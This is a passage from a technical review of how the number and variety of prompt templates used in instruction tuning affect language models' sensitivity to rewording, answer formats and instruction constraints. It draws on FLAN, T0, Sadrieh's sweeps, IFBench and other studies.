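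There is better evidence that model size matters. Among the models that Baldelli and colleagues tuned, the four with at least 12 billion parameters hardly reacted to rewording, and the most sensitive were among the smallest. But size does not fully explain the differences, because LLaMA-7B lost up to 18 points as an agent while the smaller Qwen3-4B changed little in the sampling task. The two models also differ in age and earlier training. LLaMA-7B was a base model, whereas the Qwen3 models had been instruction-tuned and may already have handled paraphrases well.

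Wang and colleagues trained models for up to 20,000 steps and found that longer training clearly made them lose more of their ability on other tasks. The effect of longer training on sensitivity to rewording is less clear. Baldelli and colleagues used two training methods, one with 189 steps and one with 1,988, and the longer one did not consistently make models more sensitive to wording. The methods also used different training targets, so this comparison tests the effect of training length only indirectly. Aissi and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 steps in their environments but did not report how the gap between prompts changed during training.

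The way the parameters change may also matter. Baldelli and colleagues froze the original model and trained a small adapter, a set of added parameters, while Wang and colleagues adjusted the whole model. An adapter is less able to overwrite existing abilities, which could help a model keep its understanding of paraphrases. But the adapter did not prevent GPT-OSS-20B's collapse in mathematics, and neither study compared the two methods on reworded prompts.

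## Does training on more templates per dataset help?

Training on more templates per dataset usually helps. The average gain on held-out tasks is a few points, mostly from better performance on the wordings a model handles worst, and each additional template adds less. The two groups that introduced instruction tuning reached opposite conclusions in 2021 about whether extra templates help, and later experiments explain part of the disagreement.

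### The FLAN and T0 experiments

Wei and colleagues held out three groups of tasks: inference, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions without a source text. They tuned models on the seven remaining groups, using one or four datasets per group and one, four or ten templates per dataset. Using more datasets per group raised the average score on the held-out tasks by almost 10%. Using more templates had a negligible effect with one dataset per group and none with four.

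They called the small effect "striking" because they had written ten templates per dataset to limit overfitting to any one template. They tentatively suggested that models this large do not easily overfit to a single tuning task.

Webson and colleagues kept the 39 tuning datasets and the number of training steps fixed and changed only the prompts. They compared a baseline that had no prompted training with models trained on one randomly chosen prompt per dataset, an average of 5.7 prompts per dataset, and an average of 8.03 (the full T0 model). They tested each model on 11 held-out datasets and recorded the median and interquartile range of accuracy across test prompts.

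Training on just one prompt per dataset raised performance substantially over the baseline but did not consistently narrow the spread. The table shows the results with more prompts per dataset.

| Average prompts per dataset | Held-out datasets where the median rose | Held-out datasets where the spread narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

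Webson and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which overstates the evidence. If extra prompts did nothing and each dataset were equally likely to improve or worsen, at least 8 of 11 medians would rise about 11% of the time, and at least 7 of 11 spreads would narrow about 27% of the time. The datasets are also not independent, since three of them are rounds of ANLI.

The results for the step from 5.7 to 8.03 templates per dataset are stronger but harder to attribute to wording. The added prompts reverse a dataset's task, for example by asking for a plausible question to a given answer. They give the model new tasks as well as new phrasings, and either could have helped. Only the step from 1 to 5.7 isolates the effect of having more wordings for the same task.

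### Adding templates one at a time

Sadrieh ran a finer version of this experiment in 2026 on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh tuned each model on one, two, three, about 5.3 or about 6.3 templates per dataset. The last setting used every usable template. The table gives the mean Rouge-L score over templates on the 11 held-out datasets, along with the scores of each dataset's worst and best template.

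| Templates per dataset | Llama: mean | Llama: worst | Llama: best | Qwen: mean | Qwen: worst | Qwen: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.274 | 0.635 | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.633 | 0.532 | 0.379 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.269 | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.392 | 0.647 |
| 5.3 | 0.522 | 0.309 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.637 |
| 6.3 | 0.541 | 0.375 | 0.630 | 0.549 | 0.452 | 0.636 |

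As the number of templates per dataset increased from one to 6.3, the mean score rose by 6.0 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. The extra templates mainly helped with weak wordings, as the worst-template score rose by about 10 points for Llama and 7 for Qwen while the best-template score hardly changed. Solvable-only local variance also fell with each increase in templates, by 23% overall for Llama and 11% for Qwen. Most of the sensitivity remained, which fits poorly with the claim that narrow templates are its main cause.

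Llama's scores dropped sharply at three templates, and even the model tuned on 5.3 templates had a slightly lower mean than the one tuned on two. Sadrieh suggests that the second template in each dataset's list is very good and the third is poor. But when Llama was tuned on a single template, the second scored only 1.2 points above the first and the third 0.9 below it, which seems too little to explain a fall of 3.6 points. The drop could also come from chance differences between training runs, which the thesis's significance tests don't measure because they only resample the test examples. Qwen's mean rose with each increase in the number of templates.

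The models with more templates also took more training steps, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In initial tests, Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training, and the T0 experiment held the number of steps constant.

The last step in the table, from 5.3 templates per dataset to the full set, also added variety in the answers. In the 5.3-template training, all templates for a dataset share the same answer text, while the full set includes templates with other answer words. Llama's worst-template score gained 6.6 points at this step, more than at any other, so variety in the answers may matter as much as variety in the questions. But the full set may also cover more datasets, because Sadrieh excluded those with fewer than three shared-answer templates from the 5.3-template training.

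### Why each new template adds less

The diminishing gains are clearer on new examples from the training tasks, scored with all of each dataset's shared-answer templates. Training on a second template per dataset raised Llama's mean from 0.581 to 0.661, and a third raised it only to 0.678. Qwen's mean rose from 0.622 to 0.659 and then to 0.677.

The simplified model of a training step described earlier gives a reason to expect this, since a step helps another template more when both would push the parameters in similar directions. Sadrieh measured the directions that different templates produce for the same examples in the 1B Llama model. Their average cosine similarity was 0.54. Suppose every pair of templates, including the unseen one, has exactly this similarity and pushes equally hard. If a model trains on the average direction of *k* templates, that average has the following similarity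 to the direction of the unseen template:

similarity = 0.54 / √((1 + 0.54(*k* − 1)) / *k*)

| Training templates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an unseen template | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The second template adds 0.08, while going from three to six adds only 0.04. Three templates give more than half of the possible improvement. The same assumption implies that averaging over about five templates shortens the step by roughly 20%, because the templates partly cancel each other out. The measured reduction was 19.7%. The calculation ignores how the model changes during training. It also covers only new wordings for a familiar dataset, and templates for a different task would probably be less similar.

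None of this shows whether gains continue with hundreds of templates per dataset, a scale that researchers have explored for questions about images.

### Can one well-chosen template replace several?

If some templates make much better training data than others, a developer could save effort by finding the best one. To test this, Sadrieh tuned the two small models on one template per dataset and varied how that template was chosen. Some runs used the first, second or third template in each dataset's list, and one used a random template. Two more used the templates on which a model already tuned on several templates had scored best and worst. The table shows mean Rouge-L on held-out tasks.

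| Tuning templates | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| First in the list | 0.481 | 0.521 |
| Second in the list | 0.493 | 0.514 |
| Third in the list | 0.472 | 0.516 |
| Random | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| Best-scoring | 0.449 | 0.532 |
| Worst-scoring | 0.421 | 0.541 |
| All 5.3 shared-answer templates | 0.522 | 0.548 |

No single template matched the full set on either model. A high score on a template was also a poor guide to its value for training. For Llama, training on the best-scoring templates worked worse than training on random ones, while for Qwen the worst-scoring templates made the best single-template training data. A model may learn less from a template it already answers well, but this doesn't explain the result for Llama, where training on the worst-scoring templates left the mean on the training tasks 19.5 points below that of the model tuned on the first template in each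 list. Sadrieh suspects that some choices made training unstable.

A template that works well for one model may not work well for another. The same template scored best for both models on about 30% of datasets, and the same template scored worst for both on about 43%. With around six templates per dataset, random picks would have agreed about one time in six, so the models agreed more often than chance but not often enough for a developer to rely on.

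The choice of template mattered even more on Qwen3 8B, where the model tuned on the first template in each list scored 8.4 points higher than the one tuned on the third. The gain from extra templates therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The model tuned on all the shared-answer templates beat the first-template model by only 1.4 points and the third-template model by 9.8. The T0 experiment has the same problem, because its one-prompt model used a single random draw. The 8.4-point gap should be treated with some caution, however, because tuning left Qwen3 8B's output layer unchanged, which Sadrieh considers a likely reason for its unusual results. Under rank classification, the two models differed by only 0.3 points.

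### Why the advantage is larger on training tasks

Sadrieh also compared single-template and multi-template tuning on larger models and on new examples from the training tasks. The table shows the difference in points between the model tuned on all shared-answer templates and the average of three models, each tuned on only the first, second or third template. Positive numbers favor the model tuned on all the templates.

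| Model | Training tasks, Rouge-L | Held-out tasks, Rouge-L | Held-out tasks, rank classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.9 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

The gain in Rouge-L was larger on training tasks than on held-out tasks for all four models, mainly because the test on training tasks reuses the tuning templates. The multi-template model was tuned on every wording in that test, while a single-template model was tuned on about one in five. On held-out tasks, all the wordings are new to both models, so only what carries over from the tuning templates can help. The different tasks in the two tests are unlikely to explain a difference of this size in all four models, although Rouge-L is harder to raise on some tasks than on others.

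Practice on the tested wordings does not fully explain the multi-template Llama 1B model's advantage. On the training tasks, that model scored 0.662 on each dataset's worst template, while the model tuned on the first template scored 0.653 on each dataset's best one, which presumably was often the template it had trained on. So the multi-template model was probably better even on the wording the other model had trained on, either because variety helped it learn the tasks or because it trained for longer.

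Neither column of Rouge-L scores separately measures performance on training tasks in new templates, but the sweep over template counts allows a rough estimate. The models tuned on one, two or three templates were scored on the training tasks in all the shared-answer templates (5.3 per dataset on average), including ones they had not seen. If each model scored as well on its own tuning templates as the model tuned on all the templates did on average (0.705 for Llama and 0.698 for Qwen), its scores on the remaining templates would be roughly as follows.

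| Templates used in tuning | Llama 3.2 1B, left-out templates | Qwen3 0.6B, left-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

By this estimate, tuning on a second wording improved the models' answers to wordings that neither run had used, as the cause claim predicts. The estimate assumes that the tuning templates were among those tested, and it can't separate the effect of variety from that of extra training steps. If the scores for each template were published, the improvement could be measured directly.

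### Templates compared with examples and datasets

Writing another template takes minutes, so its value depends on what else could be done with the same effort. In *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?*, Puri and colleagues added alternative instructions to some of the tasks in an expanded version of the Natural Instructions collection. Performance improved by up to 35%, especially where training examples were scarce. They estimate that one additional instruction was worth about 200 examples on average.

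This exchange rate between templates and examples can't be constant, because extra examples also bring diminishing gains. Adding 200 examples would greatly help a developer with 50 labelled emails, but it would enlarge a dataset at Sadrieh's cap of 10,240 examples by only 2% and would probably make no visible difference. The sweep still found clear gains from extra templates at that scale, so beyond a certain point new wordings must provide something that more examples in the old wording do not.

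It is less clear whether adding templates helps more than adding datasets. In the FLAN experiment, extra datasets helped much more. In *Retrieval of Soft Prompt Enhances Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022) left T0 unchanged and trained a separate soft prompt for each of many templates. For a new task, their method, RoSPr, retrieves the stored soft prompt that seems to fit best. They found that adding templates mattered more than adding datasets once the stored prompts covered enough types of task. This is only indirect evidence about instruction tuning, because the extra templates added soft prompts without changing the model's own parameters.

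### Why FLAN and T0 gave different answers

The number of tuning datasets probably does not explain why extra templates helped T0 but not FLAN. Each new dataset brings its own wording, so a model tuned on many datasets sees varied requests even with one template for each. This could explain why the small effect of templates in FLAN disappeared when each group contributed more datasets. But in its runs with four datasets per group, FLAN went from at most 28 wordings to at most 280 and gained nothing, while T0 went from 39 to about 220 and improved. If 28 datasets were enough to make extra templates redundant, 39 should have been too.

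Wei and colleagues favour model size as the explanation, and FLAN's 137 billion parameters are more than 12 times T0's 11 billion. The evidence in the table above is mixed. From the small model to the large one, the gain on held-out tasks fell from 4.0 to 2.4 points for Llama but rose from 3.1 to 6.3 for Qwen. The comparison is also imperfect because the small models were tuned in full and the large ones through an adapter, and 8 billion parameters is far below FLAN's size.

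The effect of model size is also hard to separate from other differences. In the FLAN study, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse on held-out tasks, while Webson and colleagues saw improvements at 3 billion. They point out that T0's base model had a different architecture and was first trained to fill in missing words, which may have prepared it better for tuning.

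The choice of test templates in FLAN may have hidden an effect of training on more templates. Wei and colleagues tested on up to ten of their own templates per dataset, usually one sentence long, and listed the permitted answers at the end of every classification prompt. Across these templates, the finished model's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 to 2.7 points on the commonsense and factual datasets, leaving little room to improve how it handled wording. The standard deviation reached 10.6 points on the inference datasets. However, the finished model had been tuned on ten templates, which could partly explain the small differences.

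T0's test prompts came from the same open call as its tuning prompts. Webson and colleagues suggest that T0's tuning prompts helped more than FLAN's because they were more varied in length and creativity. They did not test this, but an experiment could tune one copy of a base model on ten similar templates per dataset and another copy on ten varied ones.

The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is the difference in outcome measures. Wei and colleagues judged their models by the mean over templates, while Webson and colleagues also looked at the spread. In the 2026 sweep, which recorded both, the worst-template score gained between 1.7 and 2.6 times as much as the mean, so an experiment that reports only the mean misses much of the benefit. The difference in measures can't fully explain the conflict, since T0's medians rose as well. But it makes FLAN's result weaker evidence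 against template overfitting than it seems, because a negligible change in the mean is compatible with a real improvement on the worst wordings.

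## Do larger and more varied tuning collections remove the effect?

Larger tuning collections raise average scores on new tasks, but the available comparisons do not show that they remove sensitivity to wording. Their effect is hard to isolate because the number of tasks, the variety of instructions and the size of the models all changed together. A chat model from 2026 differs from T0 in all three, so if it handles paraphrases better, the improvement cannot be attributed to its tuning collection alone.

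### More tasks

FLAN covered 62 datasets in 2021. In 2022, Super-NaturalInstructions collected more than 1,600 tasks, Google's Flan 2022 collection combined that data with FLAN's and T0's, and Meta's OPT-IML drew about 2,000 tasks from eight earlier collections. Choi cites FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions as evidence that training on diverse instructions helps models generalize to new tasks, which is different from handling a familiar task in new words. OPT-IML reports separate results for new categories of task, new tasks in familiar categories and new examples of familiar tasks, but none of these results isolates the effect of wording.

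Webson and colleagues measured how extra datasets affect accuracy and spread. T0 was tuned on 39 datasets, T0+ on 49 and T0++ on 55, each with all available prompts. All three tuning sets excluded the same five inference datasets.

| Tuning datasets | Held-out datasets where the median rose | Held-out datasets where the spread narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| From 39 to 49 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

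If the extra datasets had no effect, all five medians would rise by chance only about 3% of the time at each step. The gain in accuracy is therefore probably real, although three of the five datasets are rounds of ANLI, whose results tend to move together. The spread did not improve in the same way. Adding prompts for the same datasets had narrowed it on 7 and then 8 of 11 held-out datasets, which is weak evidence that more prompts reduce the spread.

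The spread can widen even as a model improves, as happened on ANLI. Suppose the worst quarter of prompts score 33%, which is chance level for three answers, and the best quarter start at 38%. If more tuning data lifts the best quarter to 45% and leaves the worst quarter unchanged, the interquartile range grows from 5 to 12 points, and the model becomes both more useful and more sensitive to wording. On CB, however, the spread narrowed from T0 to T0+.

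### Instructions written by models

People write templates slowly, and T0's open call produced an average of 11.7 prompts per dataset. Two projects from 2022 had language models write the instructions instead. Self-Instruct started from 175 human-written tasks, prompted GPT-3 for more and discarded any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. Unnatural Instructions generated about 64,000 examples from a handful of seeds, then had a model reword the instructions, which brought the total to about 240,000.

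In such a collection most instructions occur only once, so a model gains little from the shortcut of identifying a dataset by its template.

The two methods add different kinds of variety, though. Self-Instruct mainly adds new requests, because its filter rejects overlapping instructions, including close paraphrases. The rewording step in Unnatural Instructions adds new wordings of the same request. The instructions may also share the style of the model that wrote them, and a user's phrasing could still fall outside that style. Alpaca, which was tuned on model-written data, lost more than Flan-T5 on the students' instructions, but mostly on one dataset and with a different base model, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people or models should write the instructions.

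### Larger models

The gap between scores on seen and new wordings stayed about the same as Flan-T5 grew, but those models date from 2022. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested chat models on everyday requests instead of fixed tasks. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected them. The score was a win rate, the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, so 50 means parity. The researchers took the scores for the best and worst wordings of each request, then averaged each over all requests.

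| Model | Average | Worst wording | Best wording | Best minus worst | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 32.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 53.7 | 19.1 |

The larger Llama models gave better answers on average but were no more consistent across prompt wordings. The 45-point figure, which Sadrieh repeats as the gap between the best and worst prompt, is the gap between the best and worst wording of each example. The best wording can differ from one request to the next, so no single way of writing requests would have lowered a user's scores by 45 points overall.

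Part of the rise in standard deviation from 7B to 70B comes from the 7B model's low average win rate, which limits how much its results can vary. The standard deviation can't exceed about 40 points when the average win rate is 19.5%, or about 45 points when it is 29.2%. The observed values are 34% of the maximum at 7B, 38% at 13B and 34% at 70B, so model size made hardly any difference after this correction.

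Cao and colleagues also used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models rank the paraphrases identically, to check whether different models do badly on the same wordings. The three Llama models scored 0.443, which they call moderate agreement. But random rankings by three models would average 0.33, so a W of 0.443 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.16 between two models. Across all seven models, the average correlation is about 0.11. The Llama-2 chat models presumably shared most of their tuning data, so if unfamiliar wording were the main cause of bad answers, they should have done badly on the same paraphrases more often. Noise in the judge's verdicts could also have lowered the measured agreement.

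In other work, larger models were less sensitive to how instructions were worded. Choi gave instruction-tuned Qwen3 models ten paraphrased instructions for ranking search results. The standard deviation of the ranking score across instructions fell from 0.091 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.033 at 4 billion and 0.013 at 8 billion. The smallest model scored between 0.20 and 0.48, and the largest between 0.69 and 0.73.

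Qin and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity fell with size within a model series, and the pattern held when they paraphrased open-ended instructions. Their index runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means that every strong interaction between words changed sign. The least sensitive of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still scored 1.27, roughly the score for an interaction that changes by a factor of 4.5. Size mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were more sensitive than dense models of the same family, even with a similar number of active parameters.

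The difference in measures probably explains much of the conflict. Choi averaged over search queries before comparing instructions, so changes on individual queries could cancel out. Cao and colleagues avoided this by comparing wordings within each request. A larger model can therefore have a more predictable average and still give one user a much worse answer after a small change in phrasing. The tasks also differ, since ranking passages leaves a model less freedom than writing an answer.

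Larger models do not always have steadier average accuracy across prompt formats either. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, a 2025 study of image questions, the variation fell from 7.1 to 2.6 points between a small and a large Qwen2.5-VL model but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 points between a smaller and a larger Gemma-3 model.

### Formatting changes and the methods against them

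In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared remedies for a narrower problem. They kept the words of each prompt and changed its capitalization, spacing, separators and option labels. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 multiple-choice and classification tasks from Natural Instructions, using up to 1,000 examples per task. They measured the gap between the best and worst results across ten formats, which they call spread.

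The baseline was a prompt with two worked examples in the same format as the question. Four methods competed with it:

- Batch calibration averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts that average. If a format makes "A" more likely on every question, the subtraction removes the advantage.
- Template ensembles average the answer probabilities over several formats.
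- Sensitivity-aware decoding penalizes answers whose probability changes when random tokens in the input are replaced.
- Adapter tuning trains an adapter on examples written in varied formats.

Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised accuracy. Template ensembles reduced the spread on four but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could distort the average. Adapter tuning gave by far the highest accuracy but hardly affected the spread, with one improvement, six ties and one loss. Adding a consistency penalty to adapter tuning lowered accuracy and widened the spread.

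Seleznyov and colleagues' result for adapter tuning is the most relevant to tuning collections, since that method adds variety to the training data. It contrasts with Sadrieh's finding that extra templates raise the worst scores. But Seleznyov and colleagues started from already instruction-tuned models and varied layout instead of wording, so their test does not show that paraphrases would fail too.

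Some of the gains depended on the test conditions. When the researchers made one answer correct in 90% of cases, batch calibration fell from second to third in the average ranking of methods because it assumes roughly balanced answers. Combining familiar format components in new ways hardly affected adapter tuning, but adapter tuning had improved robustness little to begin with. Training the adapter on an outside dataset lowered accuracy to below the baseline. Much of its earlier advantage therefore came from training data similar to the test data.

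How a model answered affected its stability across formats more than most of the remedies did. All eight models were less stable when they wrote their answers than when the researchers picked the most probable option. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with the most probable option.

Seleznyov and colleagues then tested two much larger models on ten of the tasks.

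| Model | Accuracy | Spread over formats | Spread with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

Majority voting means prompting the model in several formats and taking the most common answer, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. It reduced the spread in 19 of 20 model-task combinations, but the larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks.

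Format may have little systematic effect on the average spread of the larger models. With 1,000 examples and ten equally good formats, independent errors at GPT-4.1's accuracy would produce a gap of about 4.7 points between the best and worst formats, or about 3.3 if half the variation came from some questions being harder in every format. The measured gap is 3.2 points. The small models' gaps of 16 and 19 points are far larger than chance would produce. These results fit Seleznyov and colleagues' conclusion that scale improves robustness, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 also differ from the small models in their tuning data.

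### Measurements on recent models

Studies from 2026 mostly find that paraphrasing has small average effects on strong models but larger effects on individual answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared answers to original and paraphrased questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows accuracy and the rate of mismatched answers, in per cent.

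| Model | SimpleQA, original and paraphrased | Mismatch | TruthfulQA, original and paraphrased | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1, 7.1 | 21.8 | 52.3, 51.0 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8, 17.4 | 19.1 | 56.6, 55.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 15.7, 15.2 | 6.9 | 70.6, 68.2 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3, 37.4 | 13.9 | 76.3, 73.7 | 9.1 |

No model lost more than 2.6 points, but mismatch rates were several times larger than the losses. On SimpleQA, where these models are usually wrong, many mismatches may be changes from one wrong answer to another. GPT-4.1-Mini had half the mismatch rate of the more accurate GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, so a more accurate model is not always more consistent.

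*CombEval* (2026) compared counting problems generated from templates with natural-language rewrites of the same problems. Average accuracy was similar on the two versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning solved fewer problems in both versions than in either one counted separately, by more than the uncertainty in the scores. The newest and strongest models tested were more consistent between versions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to search for paraphrases that cause factual errors. Stronger models made fewer errors on any one paraphrase, but searching many paraphrases still found errors.

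*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording prompts changes models' choices about whom or what to attend to first. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 rewrites passed a check by two judges. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. The paper limits this conclusion to the rewrites it tested, and choices on individual prompts could still have changed while the overall rate stayed stable.

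Model rankings can be less stable on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models on the structural novelty of the alien creatures they invent. Replacing prompt words such as "imagine" and "alien planet" with near-synonyms changed the ranking of the models. The rank correlation between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses per paraphrase, so chance would have reordered some models even with identical wording.

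Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not reliably make models more consistent across paraphrased instructions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (ROBORMBENCH, 2026) tested models that judge robot behaviour from images and a written instruction. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. The task is specialized, so these results may not predict how the same models handle ordinary text.

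### What outsiders can't test

These studies measure prompt sensitivity, but they can't show how much of it is template overfitting. The companies behind GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do not publish their tuning data, so outside researchers can't tell which wordings the models saw during tuning. A phrase that looks unusual to a researcher may occur thousands of times in a private collection. Researchers also can't tune an otherwise identical model on different templates, or compare the tuned model with its base version if the developer hasn't released the base version.

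If a model does as well on the test wordings as on the ones it was tuned on, it may understand the request however it is worded, or its developer may have trained it on so many paraphrases that the test wordings were familiar. Both kinds of model would work equally well for a user until a request was worded in a truly new way.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) altered the vocabulary, syntax or word forms of prompts for 120 tasks and tested five chat models. Particular kinds of change often produced significant gains, which remained after controls for prompt length, variety of vocabulary and closeness to training data. If familiar wording explained most of the sensitivity, the last control should have removed most of the gains. But researchers can't search private tuning data, so this control can't account for familiarity with it.

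### Narrow spots in broad training

Researchers can still write a new test after a model has been tuned. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) does this for constraints on a response, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The usual test, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80% on it. The new test, IFBench, has 58 other types, including one that requires two statements for every question the response asks and another that requires every *N*th word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

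Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Tuning data could cause this directly. Nvidia, for example, used IFEval's own list of constraint types to generate tuning data for Nemotron-4 340B. But Pyatkin and colleagues also chose their new constraints to be challenging, so a lower score on them doesn't prove overfitting. Comparing models is more informative, because the difficulty affects them all.

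| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 81.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |

Tülu beat Qwen by 6.4 points on IFEval and trailed it by 6.1 on the new test. Greater difficulty alone would lower both scores without reversing their order, so some of Tülu's skill on IFEval was probably specific to that test. The models also differ in pretraining, which may favour Qwen on counting or copying.

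More variety helped with constraints that training had not covered. The researchers trained Tülu by reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints plus 29 new types, none of them from IFBench, and a program rewarded each response that met its constraints. The IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. When they kept the 29 new types and varied the number of IFEval constraints from 5 to 25, the IFEval score changed much more than the IFBench score. However, the training lowered the model's score for general answer quality on AlpacaEval from 33.5 to 21.3, partly because the model met constraints while neglecting the request itself.

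A tuning collection can include the right template wording but fill its slots with too narrow a range of values. Models trained on "at most *N* sentences" with values from 20 to 40 did worse on values from 1 to 20 than models trained on values from 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested values worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better.

Data selection can remove this kind of variety. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that smaller, carefully selected tuning sets improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, but the full data did better on IFEval. The paper attributes this to coverage, but the full set also contained more examples, and the study did not vary coverage and size separately.

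IFBench concerns what a request demands more than how it is phrased, so it does not directly test template overfitting. A model may understand a request to write every fifth word in French and still fail to do it. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints apply to the whole response, and it adds constraints on content and constraints that cover only part of an answer.

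## Does the effect extend to answer formats, chat markers and image questions?

A tuned model can depend on the answer format and chat markers as well as the wording of the request. Tuning on one answer format mostly improves performance on that format. Leaving out the markers that organize a chat can make a model much better or much worse, depending on the task. Models that answer questions about images also change their answers when the template changes. More varied tuning data helped with answer formats and image questions, but it is unnecessary for chat markers because software can add the same ones every time.

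### Answer formats

Most benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, although most users ask open-ended ones. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that answers a question correctly in one format also does so in others. From six multiple-choice benchmarks, they kept 11,842 questions that still make sense without the answer options. Four language models then rewrote each question in four formats, with three paraphrases per format, and checked one another's work.

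One question gives an economy's income, consumption, government spending and investment, and asks for its net exports. The multiple-choice version lists four numbers. The true-or-false version states that net exports are −50 and asks whether this is correct. The open version asks for the number, and the fill-in-the-blank version leaves a blank for it.

Liu and colleagues counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three paraphrases right. They tuned GLM4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 9,476 of the questions and tested it on the other 2,366. The table shows the percentage of test questions solved.

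| Tuning data | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open question | At least one format | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in four formats, chosen at random | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 90.4 | 17.0 |
| 30% of questions in four formats, chosen for inconsistency | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 90.2 | 17.8 |
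| All questions in four formats | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 92.2 | 19.6 |

Tuning on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points. It did not improve the open-question score, and it lowered the fill-in-the-blank score by 2.2 points, about twice the standard error of a single score. The skill mostly failed to transfer to other formats, but the model did not collapse as mT5 did when Wang, Si and colleagues tuned it on RTE. Liu and colleagues made only one pass over the data at a low learning rate, which probably limited the damage.

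The models in the two 30% rows scored about 10 points higher than the multiple-choice-only model on true-or-false questions and 4 to 6 points higher on the two formats that require a written answer. All of these models were trained on the same number of examples, so a larger training set can't explain the difference.

Liu and colleagues conclude that writing about 30% of the questions in several formats often recovers most of the gain from converting all of them. This takes 1.9 times as many examples as multiple choice alone, while converting every question takes four times as many. Choosing those questions at random recovered 88% of the gain in questions solved in at least one format, and choosing the ones on which the untuned model was least consistent recovered 75% of the gain in questions solved in all four formats. But on fill-in-the-blank and open questions, the 30% mixtures recovered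 only about 40–55% of the gain.

The at-least-one measure is also flattering, because a model that guesses on true-or-false questions will get two of three paraphrases right half the time.

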